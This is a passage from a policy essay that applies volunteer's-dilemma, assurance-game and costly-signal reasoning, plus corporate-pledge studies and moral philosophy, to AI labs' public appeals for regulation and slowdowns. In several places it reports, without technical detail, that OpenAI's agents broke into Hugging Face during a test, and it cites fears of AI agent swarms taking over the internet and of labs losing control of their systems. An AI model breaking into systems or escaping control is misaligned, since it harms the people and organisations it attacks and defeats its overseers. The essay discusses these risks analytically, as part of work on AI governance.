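The good is worth U to each of n players, and volunteering reduces a player's payoff by K, which is less than U. Nobody can tell the players apart, so we assume that each abstains with the same probability q. A player who volunteers always gets U − K. A player who abstains gets U unless all n − 1 others also abstain, which happens with probability q^(n−1), so abstaining is worth U × (1 − q^(n−1)) on average.

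If abstaining were worth more than volunteering, everyone would abstain and the good would never appear. If volunteering were worth more, everyone would volunteer, and each would then wish they had left it to the rest. The players have no reason to change what they do only when the two are worth the same:

U − K = U × (1 − q^(n−1)), which gives q = (K/U)^(1/(n−1)).

Nobody acts if all n players abstain, which has probability q^n, or (K/U)^(n/(n−1)). If volunteering costs a quarter of what the good is worth to each player, as in the table for the two labs, the formulas give these results:

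| Players | Chance that each one volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

The first few additional players account for most of the increase in the chance that nobody acts. However large the group becomes, that chance never rises above K/U, which is 25%. The players also gain nothing by hoping that someone else will step in, because their average payoff is U − K, the same as they would have got by volunteering.

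The formula is awkward for people who say that AI threatens everyone's survival. If any one of the five leading labs could do a job that protected them all, and doing it would cost that lab only a hundredth of what the protection was worth to it, the chance that none of them did it would be about 0.3%. When such a job stays undone, the labs' leaders probably either value it less than their speeches suggest or don't believe one lab's work would be enough.

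People volunteer more often than the formula predicts. In *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993), students played for money, and volunteering cost half the value of the good. The formula predicts that 50% would abstain in pairs and 84% in groups of five, but only 39% and 72% did. At those rates, nobody would volunteer in about 15% of pairs and 19% of groups of five, so the larger groups would do only slightly worse.

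Labs can also watch one another, which the students could not. In *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Weesie (1994) showed that players who can see what the others do have to decide how long to wait, hoping someone else will act first. The more likely problem for labs is therefore delay, which may still be serious because only a few months separate one generation of models from the next.

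In his 1985 analysis, Diekmann found that the question of what a rational player should do has a definite answer only if the players can talk freely. The labs can talk, within the limits of competition law, so they can agree on who does a job that needs only one of them. An open letter that calls for the job to be done without settling who will do it misses the main advantage of talking.

### Does the strongest player step up?

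Powerful actors are rarely equal. In the equilibrium where players randomise, standard theory predicts that the stronger players, for whom acting is easier, will volunteer less often than the weaker ones. This is because each player's chance of abstaining has to keep the others undecided. A weak player, who finds volunteering harder, will consider it only if there is a high risk that nobody else will act, so the strong player has to abstain often. Diekmann pointed out how absurd this is. If three people see someone drowning and only one of them can swim, the theory predicts that the non-swimmers are more likely to jump in than the swimmer.

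His students behaved more sensibly than theory predicted, at least in pairs. In one game, the good was worth 100, and volunteering cost the strong player 20 and the weak player 80. Theory predicted that the strong player would abstain 80% of the time and the weak player 20%, but only 16% of the strong players abstained, compared with 93% of the weak ones. Apparently both players saw that the strong one was the natural volunteer. This pattern did not hold in groups of five, where the strong player's cost was 40 and everybody else's was 50. There, the strong players abstained 70% of the time, about as often as players in a group of equals.

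Practice seems to help. In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) had 252 students play 30 rounds of a game in which one player could steal from the rest. Any victim could pay to get everybody's money back. In the first 15 rounds, which gave the main results, 47% of victims paid in groups with two equal victims, compared with 24% in groups with five. The larger groups still recovered the money about as often, because they had more people who might pay.

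In other groups, acting cost one victim 25 units and the others 35. These stronger victims acted 88% of the time when there were two victims and 73% when there were five. By rounds 11 to 15, the figures were 90% and 84%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The researchers looked for this learning effect only after seeing the results, so the finding needs to be replicated.

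People follow this pattern even when acting loses them money. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, used a similar game with three victims. When acting was worth the cost, someone acted in 81% of thefts in groups with one stronger victim and in 73% in groups of equals. They then raised the cost above what a victim could recover, so that a selfish player would never act. Someone still acted in 60% of thefts in the unequal groups and 44% in the equal ones.

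The cost differences were small, and the computer assigned them arbitrarily. Being the obvious candidate seems to have mattered at least as much as having an incentive, although the two effects could not be separated in the 2018 experiment. This is some experimental support for naming a party, even if the choice of party is partly arbitrary.

In AI, the obvious candidate to act depends on the task, and people disagree about who it is. A government can compel every lab in its territory, while the leading lab knows the most about its own models, so each can say the other should act. The students could not make that argument, because their instructions told them who could act at the lowest cost.

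### Rich players have to go first

The stealing games need only one volunteer, but some dangers can be averted only if many people contribute. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) studied this kind of danger in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, with 240 students in groups of six. Each student began with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, the group had a 50% chance of losing everything.

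This is an assurance game, in which players should give nothing if they expect the others to give nothing, but pay a fair share if they expect everyone else to. To create inequality, the computer set the players' contributions for the first three rounds. In the unequal groups, it took €4 a round from half the players and nothing from the rest, so when the players took over, the poor ones had €28 left and the rich ones had €40. In half of all the groups, players could also announce twice during the game how much they planned to give, but the announcements weren't binding.

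| | Groups that reached the target, no pledges | Groups that reached the target, with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal players** | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| **Rich and poor players** | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With ten groups in each condition, chance could account for some of these differences. The pattern among the rich players is clearer. In the first round where they could choose, they gave an average of €3.17 in unequal groups that succeeded and €2.06 in those that failed. In the failing groups, they gave less over the whole game than the poor players did (€12.83 against €18.17). The poor players weren't willing to make up the difference when rich players gave less. When the researchers asked whether the rich should contribute more, 90% of the poor players agreed, but only 62% of the rich players did.

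Talking helped, but the messages were unlike most of the appeals of 2026. Each player stated how much they would pay, and the others could then see whether they paid it. No one could tell the group to raise €120 without stating their own share. If the labs are in an assurance game, the equivalent would be for a leading lab to announce and begin a specific slowdown of its own, early enough for others to respond. A lab that waits for everyone else to agree is behaving like the rich players in the groups that failed, although those players did not risk losing ground to a competitor.

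### A danger line that nobody can see

Tavoni's students knew they needed exactly €120, but nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be, or how fast development has to go, before its developers lose control. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how much it matters not to know the threshold in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, with 400 students in groups of ten.

The students bought chips for a common pool. Each could buy ten at €0.10 and another ten at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool held fewer chips than a danger threshold, everybody lost about €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group total and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

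When the groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 18 of 20 avoided the loss. It made no significant difference whether they knew the size of the loss or only that it would be between €10 and €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, all 20 groups suffered the loss. Sixteen never reached 100 chips, and the other four still had at least an 80% chance of failing.

The players' incentives explain this well. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the nine others have bought 15 chips each, buying 15 yourself costs you only €6 and prevents every player from losing €15. You are *pivotal*, meaning that your choice alone would change the outcome. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. To you, that chip is worth €0.15 in reduced risk plus the €0.05 return. Once you have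 used up the cheap chips, the next one costs €1, so you keep your money, even though the chip is worth €2 to the group. Uncertainty about the threshold has turned an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

The students also proposed more but gave less when they did not know the threshold. With a known threshold and a known loss, they proposed an average of 152 chips for the group and gave 151. When only the threshold was uncertain, they proposed 166 and gave 77, and 82% of them gave less than they had pledged. They said afterwards that they had used their proposals to motivate the others. They were playing for small sums, but a prisoner's dilemma gives labs and governments the same reason to ask others for more than they intend to do themselves.

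*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* reports later experiments in which Barrett and Dannenberg confirmed their prediction that groups would succeed when uncertainty about the threshold was small and fail once it passed a dividing line. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, buying that extra €1 chip would be worthwhile only if the uncertain range were narrower than about 16 chips. An uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than having no threshold, according to the review of these experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

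For AI, this suggests that better evidence about where control would fail could encourage cooperation more than further warnings about how terrible losing control would be. Evaluators could supply some of that evidence. Barrett argued in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when everyone knows the real threshold, the danger of crossing it enforces an agreement to stay clear of it. An artificial line, such as the capability limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November, lacks that deterrent. A lab that crossed it slightly might suffer no harm, so somebody would have to penalise the lab.

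Barrett and Dannenberg drew a similar conclusion about climate treaties. They recommended changing countries' incentives in other ways, such as through trade restrictions like those the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, used against countries outside it. If a country would lose more from reduced trade than it gains by free riding, it will want to join as long as others do. Governments could put similar pressure on AI labs by reserving public contracts or access to advanced chips for those that accept limits, though this would do little about a rival state that makes its own chips.

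### Total effort, weakest effort or best effort

How much one lab can achieve also depends on how separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives to economists' usual assumption that efforts add up. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution determines what everybody gets, as when each household on a low island maintains its own stretch of sea wall and the water comes in at the lowest point. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when several teams are looking for a vaccine and only one needs to succeed.

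These types produce different amounts of free riding. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) predicted the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods, and its experiments strongly confirmed this. A household that neglects its stretch of wall floods itself along with its neighbours, while a team that gives up on the vaccine may still get it if another team succeeds.

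AI safety contains all three types. Keeping dangerous systems contained is mostly a weakest-link problem. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it made no difference how carefully Anthropic or DeepMind ran their own tests. Finding and fixing flaws in the world's software before attackers exploit them is closer to a total-effort problem, since each fix helps a little. Alignment research is best-shot to the extent that one lab can solve a problem and publish the solution. But the benefit then depends on every lab using it, including those that would have to delay a release to do so, which makes it a weakest-link problem again.

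The weakest-link cases support the labs' claim that no one can succeed alone. Each lab's restraint is also more valuable to the others in these cases, which is the same reason Harrison and Hirshleifer found so little free riding. But any one participant can make the whole effort fail. Among Barrett and Dannenberg's groups that knew both the threshold and the loss, two failed, each because one person gave far less than they had pledged. A lab that doesn't believe in the danger, or cares more about winning, could undermine the other labs' efforts in the same way.

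The comparison with a sea wall leaves out the time a reckless lab needs to catch up. Water finds the lowest point immediately, but a lab that is a year behind can't yet build the most dangerous systems. In the meantime, a careful leader can slow down and use the time to improve its safeguards and help others prepare. Even if no one can solve the whole problem alone, a leading lab can therefore reduce it by itself, by an amount that depends on the size of its lead.

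The economic excuse for not acting is weakest for best-shot work, because one lab can do it alone and loses little to competitors by doing so. But Harrison and Hirshleifer's results also predict the most free riding on this kind of work, so safety tools that everybody could use are likely to go unbuilt unless someone takes on the job.

### How to tell which game the labs are in

Labs can say they are trapped even when they aren't, so their actions are better evidence than their statements. The most useful test would be to offer them an enforceable agreement to slow together, with inspections and penalties that apply to every lab. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma should accept, because slowing together is worth 3 to it and racing together only 1, and so should a lab in an assurance game. A lab that refuses a workable agreement is in neither game, because it prefers racing together to slowing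 together, so it can no longer blame its rivals for the race.

In November, Anthropic asked for a law that would bind every lab, including itself. That is consistent with being willing to accept a binding agreement, but nobody has offered the labs one yet. The US government's position is harder to interpret. Bessent's remark that "the Chinese won't pause" suggests an assurance problem that verification might solve. But Trump's wish to keep the American lead suggests that he might refuse to slow down even if China agreed to.

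A lab's response once its rivals have verifiably slowed would show which of the other two games it is in. In an assurance game it slows too and has no reason to cheat, while in a prisoner's dilemma it speeds up wherever the inspectors aren't looking. No frontier lab has yet seen its rivals verifiably slow, so nobody can say which game the labs are in. If a lab made a *conditional commitment*, a promise to act if named others do the same, outsiders could at least check afterwards whether it kept the promise.

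A volunteer's dilemma should be easier to recognise, because once one lab has done the job, the others stop worrying about it. Embedded evaluators didn't follow that pattern, since Altman promised to match Anthropic's. Each team can vouch only for the lab it works in, so one lab's team could not be enough for all of them.

In a strict prisoner's dilemma, no lab would ever slow down alone, yet Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next training run didn't depend on anyone else. Either a delay of that length does the company little harm, or its leaders value something besides their position in the race. In both cases, other labs could probably manage short delays of their own, so the prisoner's dilemma is a weaker excuse for refusing a short pause than a long one.

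## Third view: appeals benefit those who sign them

Diffusion of responsibility and collective-action problems can both hold back a signer who truly wants the danger reduced. According to the strategic explanation, companies publish appeals for much the same reason they buy advertising, whether or not they want the danger reduced.

An appeal takes a few days to draft and can impress customers, recruits and regulators who care about safety. Once a company has asked the government to act, people may hold the government responsible for what happens next. If Congress passes a law, the company has a good chance of helping to write it, and if Congress does nothing, the company can say that it warned everyone. A company that didn't care about the danger would benefit in the same ways, so an outsider can't learn much from the signature alone.

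### Passing on the choice and the blame

Machiavelli advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others and to hand out favours themselves. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) quote him at the start of *Shifting the Blame*, which tested whether this advice works.

Students in Zurich played in groups of four with 20 points to divide. Player A could choose a fair split, which gave everybody 5 points, or an unfair one, which gave A and B 9 points each and the other two players 1 point each. A could also pass the choice to B, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one of the other two players could spend 1 point to take up to 7 points away from anyone in the group. In a separate version, A could leave the choice to a die but not to B.

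| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A passed the choice to B, who chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A left the choice to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

B gained as much as A did from the unfair split, so A could guess that B might choose it, and 40% of the Bs who got the choice did. The other players still mostly punished B. On average, A earned 5.93 points by passing the choice on, 4.80 by choosing the fair split and 4.73 by choosing the unfair one.

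Many of the As apparently anticipated this. 17% passed the choice on when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. Each figure comes from only about 35 players, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. In a version with ten rounds, the As passed the choice on more often as they gained experience, and the other players never learned to punish them more for it.

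The die is the part of the experiment most like the excuse "Competition forces us", because a race between companies, like a die, has no will that anyone could blame. Letting the die choose reduced A's punishment, but only by a little over half as much as letting a person choose. A company that wanted to avoid blame would therefore do better to blame a government than to blame the race.

An appeal should shift less blame than this, though, because A gave up the choice and B could not refuse it. A lab that asks Congress for a speed limit on AI development still decides whether to train its next model, and Congress can refuse to set one.

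But people sometimes excuse a player who kept full control. Bartling and Fischbacher describe a 2011 experiment by Coffman in which one player could either keep $10 rather than share it with a recipient, or take the $10 from an intermediary, who then had nothing to share with the recipient. The recipient got nothing either way, yet an onlooker punished the player less for going through the intermediary.

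Using a go-between can also make people's decisions more selfish. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher summarise the explanation as diffusion of responsibility, in which the person who hires the agent feels less responsible and the agent feels that they are only following orders. Companies' lobbyists and trade associations are agents of this kind, so executives could sincerely support regulation in public while people they pay work against it.

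### What signatories did next

In August 2019, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, said that a corporation should serve its customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as its shareholders. The 181 executives who signed the statement promised to "deliver value to all of them".

In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, the legal scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) reasoned that a chief executive who expected the statement to change the company would have taken it to the board of directors. They contacted 173 of the companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that gave a clear answer, 47 said the chief executive had approved it without a board vote. Most companies didn't answer, but there is no obvious reason why those with board approval would have been less likely to reply.

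The Roundtable's president, Joshua Bolten, replied that most of the signatories believed they were already running their companies this way, so they had no reason to ask their boards. That is a decent defence against the charge of bypassing the board, but Bolten also conceded by making it that most signatories weren't promising anything new, which was Bebchuk and Tallarita's point.

The Roundtable also gave four examples of how companies would meet their commitments. Two were calls for the government to raise the federal minimum wage and to make it easier for part-time students to get federal financial aid. A company that wants its own employees to earn more can raise their pay without a change in the federal minimum.

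In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) followed 128 of the signatory companies for two years and collected more than 600 of their documents. Shareholders at 26 of the companies submitted proposals about putting the statement into practice. All 26 companies opposed the proposals, and most said that signing didn't require them to change anything. Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the statement was "mostly for show".

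Documents can lag behind conduct, so Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023) looked at conduct in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* They compared 141 signatory companies with 3,961 others, weighted to resemble the signatories in size, industry and other respects. In 2018 and 2020, signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have received a federal penalty. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 points for environmental ones. Signatories also spent 4.4 times as much on lobbying. After they signed, their record of violations did not improve relative to that of the other companies.

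Signing didn't cause the earlier violations. Companies with poor records may have had more reason to want a better reputation, as the strategic explanation predicts. The signatories were no worse on two more serious measures, major settlements of employment lawsuits and sanctions for financial misconduct. The follow-up was also short, and the pandemic fell in the middle of it.

Dammann and Lawrence (2024) reached a more favorable conclusion in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*. Signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to leave Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They also had better *ESG scores*, which are commercial ratings of a company's environmental, social and governance record, and their scores for the treatment of employees and communities kept improving. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found higher scores but argue that these ratings mostly reflect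 how much a company discloses, not whether it obeys the law. Penalties are better evidence because companies don't choose whether regulators report them. Leaving Russia is also evidence of how companies acted, but the difference was small.

### When a signature brings in money

Investors have a similar pledge, the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment. Like the banks that later joined climate alliances, signatories make a public promise about how they will use other people's money. They agree to consider environmental, social and governance issues when they invest, pay an annual fee and report each year on what they have done.

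Kim and Yoon (2021), in *Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG*, studied actively managed mutual funds in the United States. After fund managers signed the principles, their funds' inflow of new money rose by 4.9% a quarter for six quarters. The average ESG score of the companies in the funds did not improve on any of three rating firms' measures. Kim and Yoon could not see whether managers had privately pressed companies to improve. But signing was good for business, and it carried little risk because the organisation behind the principles expelled nobody during the years studied.

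In a wider comparison, signing looks more meaningful in some countries. *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) compared 684 signatories with other institutional investors worldwide between 2003 and 2017. Outside the United States, signatories' portfolios scored 13% of a standard deviation higher than non-signatories', and scores rose by a similar amount after an investor signed. The difference is small, since a randomly chosen signatory would have a higher-scoring portfolio than a randomly chosen non-signatory about 54% of the time.

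In the United States, signatories did no better than other investors, and those that reported not using ESG criteria did worse, by 26% of a standard deviation. American signatories, which changed least, attracted more money after joining, while signatories elsewhere did not.

Gibson Brandon and colleagues suggest that commercial motives are only part of the reason. American investors were also unsure whether they could legally consider anything besides returns. After the UK Law Commission clarified in 2013 that British investors could, British signatories improved their portfolios relative to other British investors. Some signers who seem insincere may therefore be waiting for legal permission. AI labs say they are also waiting for legal permission to agree to slow down together.

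### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Sacks used the term slightly differently, for a law that large companies want because it hurts small ones more. In response to Amodei's November proposals, he argued that audits and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (quoted by VandeHei and Allen). He said such rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

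Sacks's argument is stronger if compliance costs are fixed, because they then take a larger share of a small developer's revenue. Suppose compliance costs every developer $20 million a year. A lab with revenue of $40 billion would spend 0.05% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. A law could avoid this by exempting small developers, and a company that supported the exemption would be hard to accuse of capture. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. An exemption broad enough to satisfy Sacks might leave some dangerous models outside the law.

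Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have also suggested that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead, as Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*. That would depend on which companies had to slow down. If only the most advanced labs had to observe the waiting period that Amodei proposed, the companies behind them could catch up, but if every company had to wait, the order would stay roughly the same. Leaders who negotiated the terms among themselves, perhaps under an antitrust exemption, would be well placed to choose a waiting period that applied to everyone.

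If the aim were a freeze, companies that trail the leader would probably object. But in September, the heads of three of Anthropic's rivals backed a slowdown. This is only weak evidence against Sacks and Gurley's view, because agreeing in principle committed most of them to nothing.

### Public requests and private lobbying

Critics who allege capture object to what companies ask for publicly, but Alex Bores, one of the state legislators behind the September joint statement, accused companies of secretly asking for the opposite. In a post Axios quoted that month, he wrote that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists and trade associations "to do the very opposite". His example was OpenAI, which he said had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states.

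Bores sponsors AI laws himself, so he isn't neutral. According to Axios, OpenAI responded that it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Those safeguards may be good, but a company can withdraw a voluntary policy at any time, and Bores's complaint was about mandatory audits.

A company could oppose an audit requirement in Massachusetts and support a national one without contradicting itself, because it might otherwise face fifty different sets of rules. But OpenAI's June blueprint deferred to elected governments, which include state legislatures. To show that it objects only to having different rules in each state, OpenAI would have to put comparable effort into passing a national audit requirement at least as strict as the Massachusetts one.

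Anthropic faced a similar complaint in October, when Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

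The bill fits Bores's charge only in part. Anthropic had publicly asked for regulation and was also asking for it privately, but in a milder form than you would expect from its warnings. If a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within a year, as Amodei feared in September, a government that had to prove imminent catastrophe in court might well act too late. The bill fits the capture charge even less well, because looser rules for evaluators and fewer state laws would help small developers as well as Anthropic. It looks most like ordinary lobbying by a company that accepts regulation but wants it to be light.

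### What makes a signal costly

Appeals are weak evidence of sincerity because they are *cheap talk*, meaning statements that cost sincere and insincere speakers equally little. A *costly signal* is an action that costs an insincere company more than a sincere one, and too much for the insincere company to copy. If sending the signal is worth B to either kind of company, it separates them only when B is more than the sincere company's cost and less than the insincere company's.

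Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $50 million to a lab, and hosting outside evaluators costs $20 million in staff time. If the evaluators can publish what they find, a lab that breaks its safety promises also stands to lose $100 million in business, so only a lab that keeps its promises gains by inviting them. If the evaluators can't publish, both kinds of lab gain by inviting them, and the public can't tell the two apart.

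Accepting evaluators who can publish their findings can be much stronger evidence of a lab's sincerity than signing an open letter. If half of all labs are sincere, and 90% of the sincere ones and 80% of the insincere ones would sign a letter, a lab's signature should raise your confidence in its sincerity only from 50% to 53%. If 90% of sincere labs but only 20% of insincere ones would accept such evaluators, a lab's acceptance should raise your confidence from 50% to 82%.

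This makes the evaluators' independence important. Anthropic has suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Olson reported that sceptics object to financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Those ties don't show that METR would hide anything, but giving an evaluator access won't convince outsiders of much if they expect it to be lenient.

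Four days after Amodei's September essay, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* complained that nobody had said which model the essay would delay. Anthropic has since delayed its next training run. Any lab that delays loses time, but one that believes in the danger gets something it values in return, so the delay is better evidence than the essay that Anthropic believes in the danger. It would be weaker evidence if Anthropic had needed to wait anyway, for example because it was short of chips.

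Asking for a law is least risky when the officials being asked have already refused. By November, the president and the Speaker of the House had both rejected a slowdown, so a lab could ask for strict legislation with little risk of getting it soon. Endorsing a particular bill that has the votes to pass, or spending a lobbying budget on it, would be riskier. What labs do in state capitals and congressional offices is therefore better evidence of their intentions than what they publish.

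An appeal can benefit those who sign it even when, in theory, it should convince nobody. Ceccarelli, Glossner and Homanen (2022) note, citing 1973 work by the economist Michael Spence, that markets may discount voluntary disclosures that are hard to verify. Yet the American funds in Kim and Yoon's study attracted more money simply by signing.

### Why a mixed motive doesn't refute the warning

The investor Gavin Baker said in September that Amodei was surely sincere, and also that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Both could easily be true. A roofer who says your roof is about to collapse wants the work, but he may still be right. His interest is a reason to trust his word less and to inspect the roof.

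Some of the evidence about AI can be checked in this way. Hugging Face detected the July break-in itself, and it had no reason to advertise OpenAI's models. Other evidence is harder to check because it concerns unreleased systems that only the labs have seen. Access for independent evaluators would be most useful for these systems, because the labs' motives matter most there.

Some of what lab employees say would make poor advertising. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios. VandeHei and Allen cite a report by their colleague Madison Mills that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. A company could try to profit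 even from these statements, since a product that frightens its makers sounds powerful. Olson reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of $2 trillion while warning that its technology might destroy humanity. But admitting that it has no plan for alignment is unlikely to help a company win over customers or regulators.

The critics have interests too. Olson lists business leaders who favour open models partly because they are cheaper and offer protection from competition by the frontier labs. If having an interest in a claim were enough to refute it, the objections to a slowdown would fail along with the arguments for one.

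People's motives matter more when they propose a law than when they warn of a danger, because the terms of a law often depend on who drafted it, while whether AI is dangerous doesn't depend on who benefits from saying so. A legislator can believe everything Amodei says about the danger and still ask someone other than Anthropic to write the bill.

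## Fourth view: asking others can be the right act

A company can be right to call on others to act even if it profits from doing so. The moral explanation is that someone who can't remove a danger alone ought to press those who can. Philosophers have developed this defence most fully for climate change, where it has the odd implication that you may keep polluting as long as you campaign for a law to stop you.

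### The Sunday drive

Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, considered someone who takes a gas-guzzling car out on a Sunday for fun. He examined the moral principles that might forbid the drive and concluded that none does. The drive is neither sufficient for global warming, which needs the emissions of many other people, nor necessary, because the planet will warm even if this driver stays at home. The driver's real obligation is to get governments to do their job, even if that means campaigning to make Sunday drives illegal.

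*It's Not My Fault* denies only that the driver has an obligation to stay at home. It accepts that staying at home would be morally better and that publicly condemning wasteful driving might be justified. In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) narrowed the claim further, to people who emit "reasonable amounts" of greenhouse gases for enjoyment.

The philosopher Godoy separates direct duties, such as cutting your own emissions, from indirect duties to press governments and other collective agents to act. On Sinnott-Armstrong's view, the driver has only an indirect duty. A lab that keeps training models while asking Congress to limit the speed of AI development might want to claim that it, too, has only an indirect duty.

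But the argument works only for someone whose own contribution is negligible, and a frontier lab's isn't. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without help from another lab's models, so one company's test was enough to cause the harm. A lab can still say that its work isn't necessary for the larger danger, and that refusing to do it is pointless, because a rival would soon build the same thing. Even where this *replacement excuse* holds, it doesn't clear a lab of blame for harm caused by its own carelessness.

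Governments can rely on the argument even less, because Sinnott-Armstrong gives them the job of preventing the disaster. A government that calls on others to act can call only on other governments.

Some philosophers doubt that the argument works even for the driver. In *Is It All For Nothing?*, Freiman (2023) objects that one person's political action is usually as futile as one person's restraint. The chance of casting the decisive vote in an American presidential election is roughly one in 60 million, and a climate protest would achieve as much with one fewer marcher. Voting well also takes work, because the voter has to find out which policies would reduce emissions. Freiman argues that if futility excuses the driver from staying at home, it also excuses the driver from campaigning. He takes no position on whether futility cancels a duty.

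The same symmetry has the opposite implication for powerful actors. If an actor is important enough for its appeals to matter, its own conduct usually matters too. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman replied the same day and the president responded the next day. Amodei's appeal wasn't futile, and his company's training runs also have consequences.

The defence fits ordinary employees better. An engineer who quits a lab in protest probably delays it very little, so signing a letter may be the most useful thing that engineer can do. But Freiman's objection then applies to the signature, because a letter with 1,134 names would have had the same effect with 1,133. Any duty ordinary employees have to sign must therefore rest on something other than the effect of one more name.

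### Five strangers and a fallen tree

Suppose five strangers come across a man pinned under a tree that takes five people to lift. It would be absurd to say they may all walk on. Yet that seems to follow, because none of them has a duty to lift a tree that none can lift alone, and the five together don't seem to have a duty either, since they have no way of deciding anything as a group.

Collins proposes a solution in *Collectives' duties and collectivization duties*. She holds that only moral agents can have duties to act, and that a group is an agent only if it has enough structure. She calls such a group a collective. Individuals who aren't yet a collective have *collectivization duties*, which are duties to form one. Once formed, the collective has the duty to do what none of them could do alone. On her view, each of the five strangers must therefore help turn the group into a team, perhaps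 just by shouting "on three".

Each frontier lab is a collective in this sense, but the labs together are more like the strangers. The Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework that state legislators requested in September would give them a way to make joint decisions. On Collins's view, each lab has a duty to work towards a framework like this, as far as competition law permits, even before it is sure the others will join.

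Collins comes closer still to defending appeals in *Beyond Individualism*, where she argues that people have a duty to signal their willingness to coordinate when they could do more good together than separately. A stranger who calls out "I'll lift if you will" does this, but one who remarks that somebody really ought to move that tree doesn't tell the others what to expect. Anthropic's June post, in which the company said it expected to slow down if others verifiably did, was a weak signal of willingness. The July letter was closer to the remark about the tree, since it committed its signatories to nothing.

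Collins also holds that members of a group must help it fulfil its duties, as the citizens of a wealthy state must. If this extends to companies, an employee who signs a letter to the government still has a duty to press their employer, whom they can influence more easily than the government. A reader commenting on thezvi's post about the July letter thought employees' letters worked best when aimed at management. The reader's example was the 2023 letter that pushed OpenAI's board to bring back Altman. Staff threatened in that letter to leave for Microsoft, so the board knew it could lose them if it ignored the letter.

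A duty to form a group doesn't settle who goes first, so organising the group is itself a volunteer's dilemma. All five strangers can be willing to lift, but each can still be waiting for someone else to start counting.

### Knowing that the others know

Appeals can also help people act together by changing what they know about one another. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that public ceremonies create *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Chwe used the idea to explain why companies pay so much for Super Bowl ads, especially for products that are more useful when other people buy them too. A viewer learns about the product and knows that millions of others have just heard of it.

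The extra layers matter in an assurance game, where each lab wants to slow down only if it expects the other to. Suppose Lab A learns privately that Lab B is willing to slow down. B doesn't know that A has found out, or whether A is willing, so B plans to race. A can work this out, so A races too, even though it knows both would rather slow down. If both had announced their willingness on the same stage, neither would have had this reason to race.

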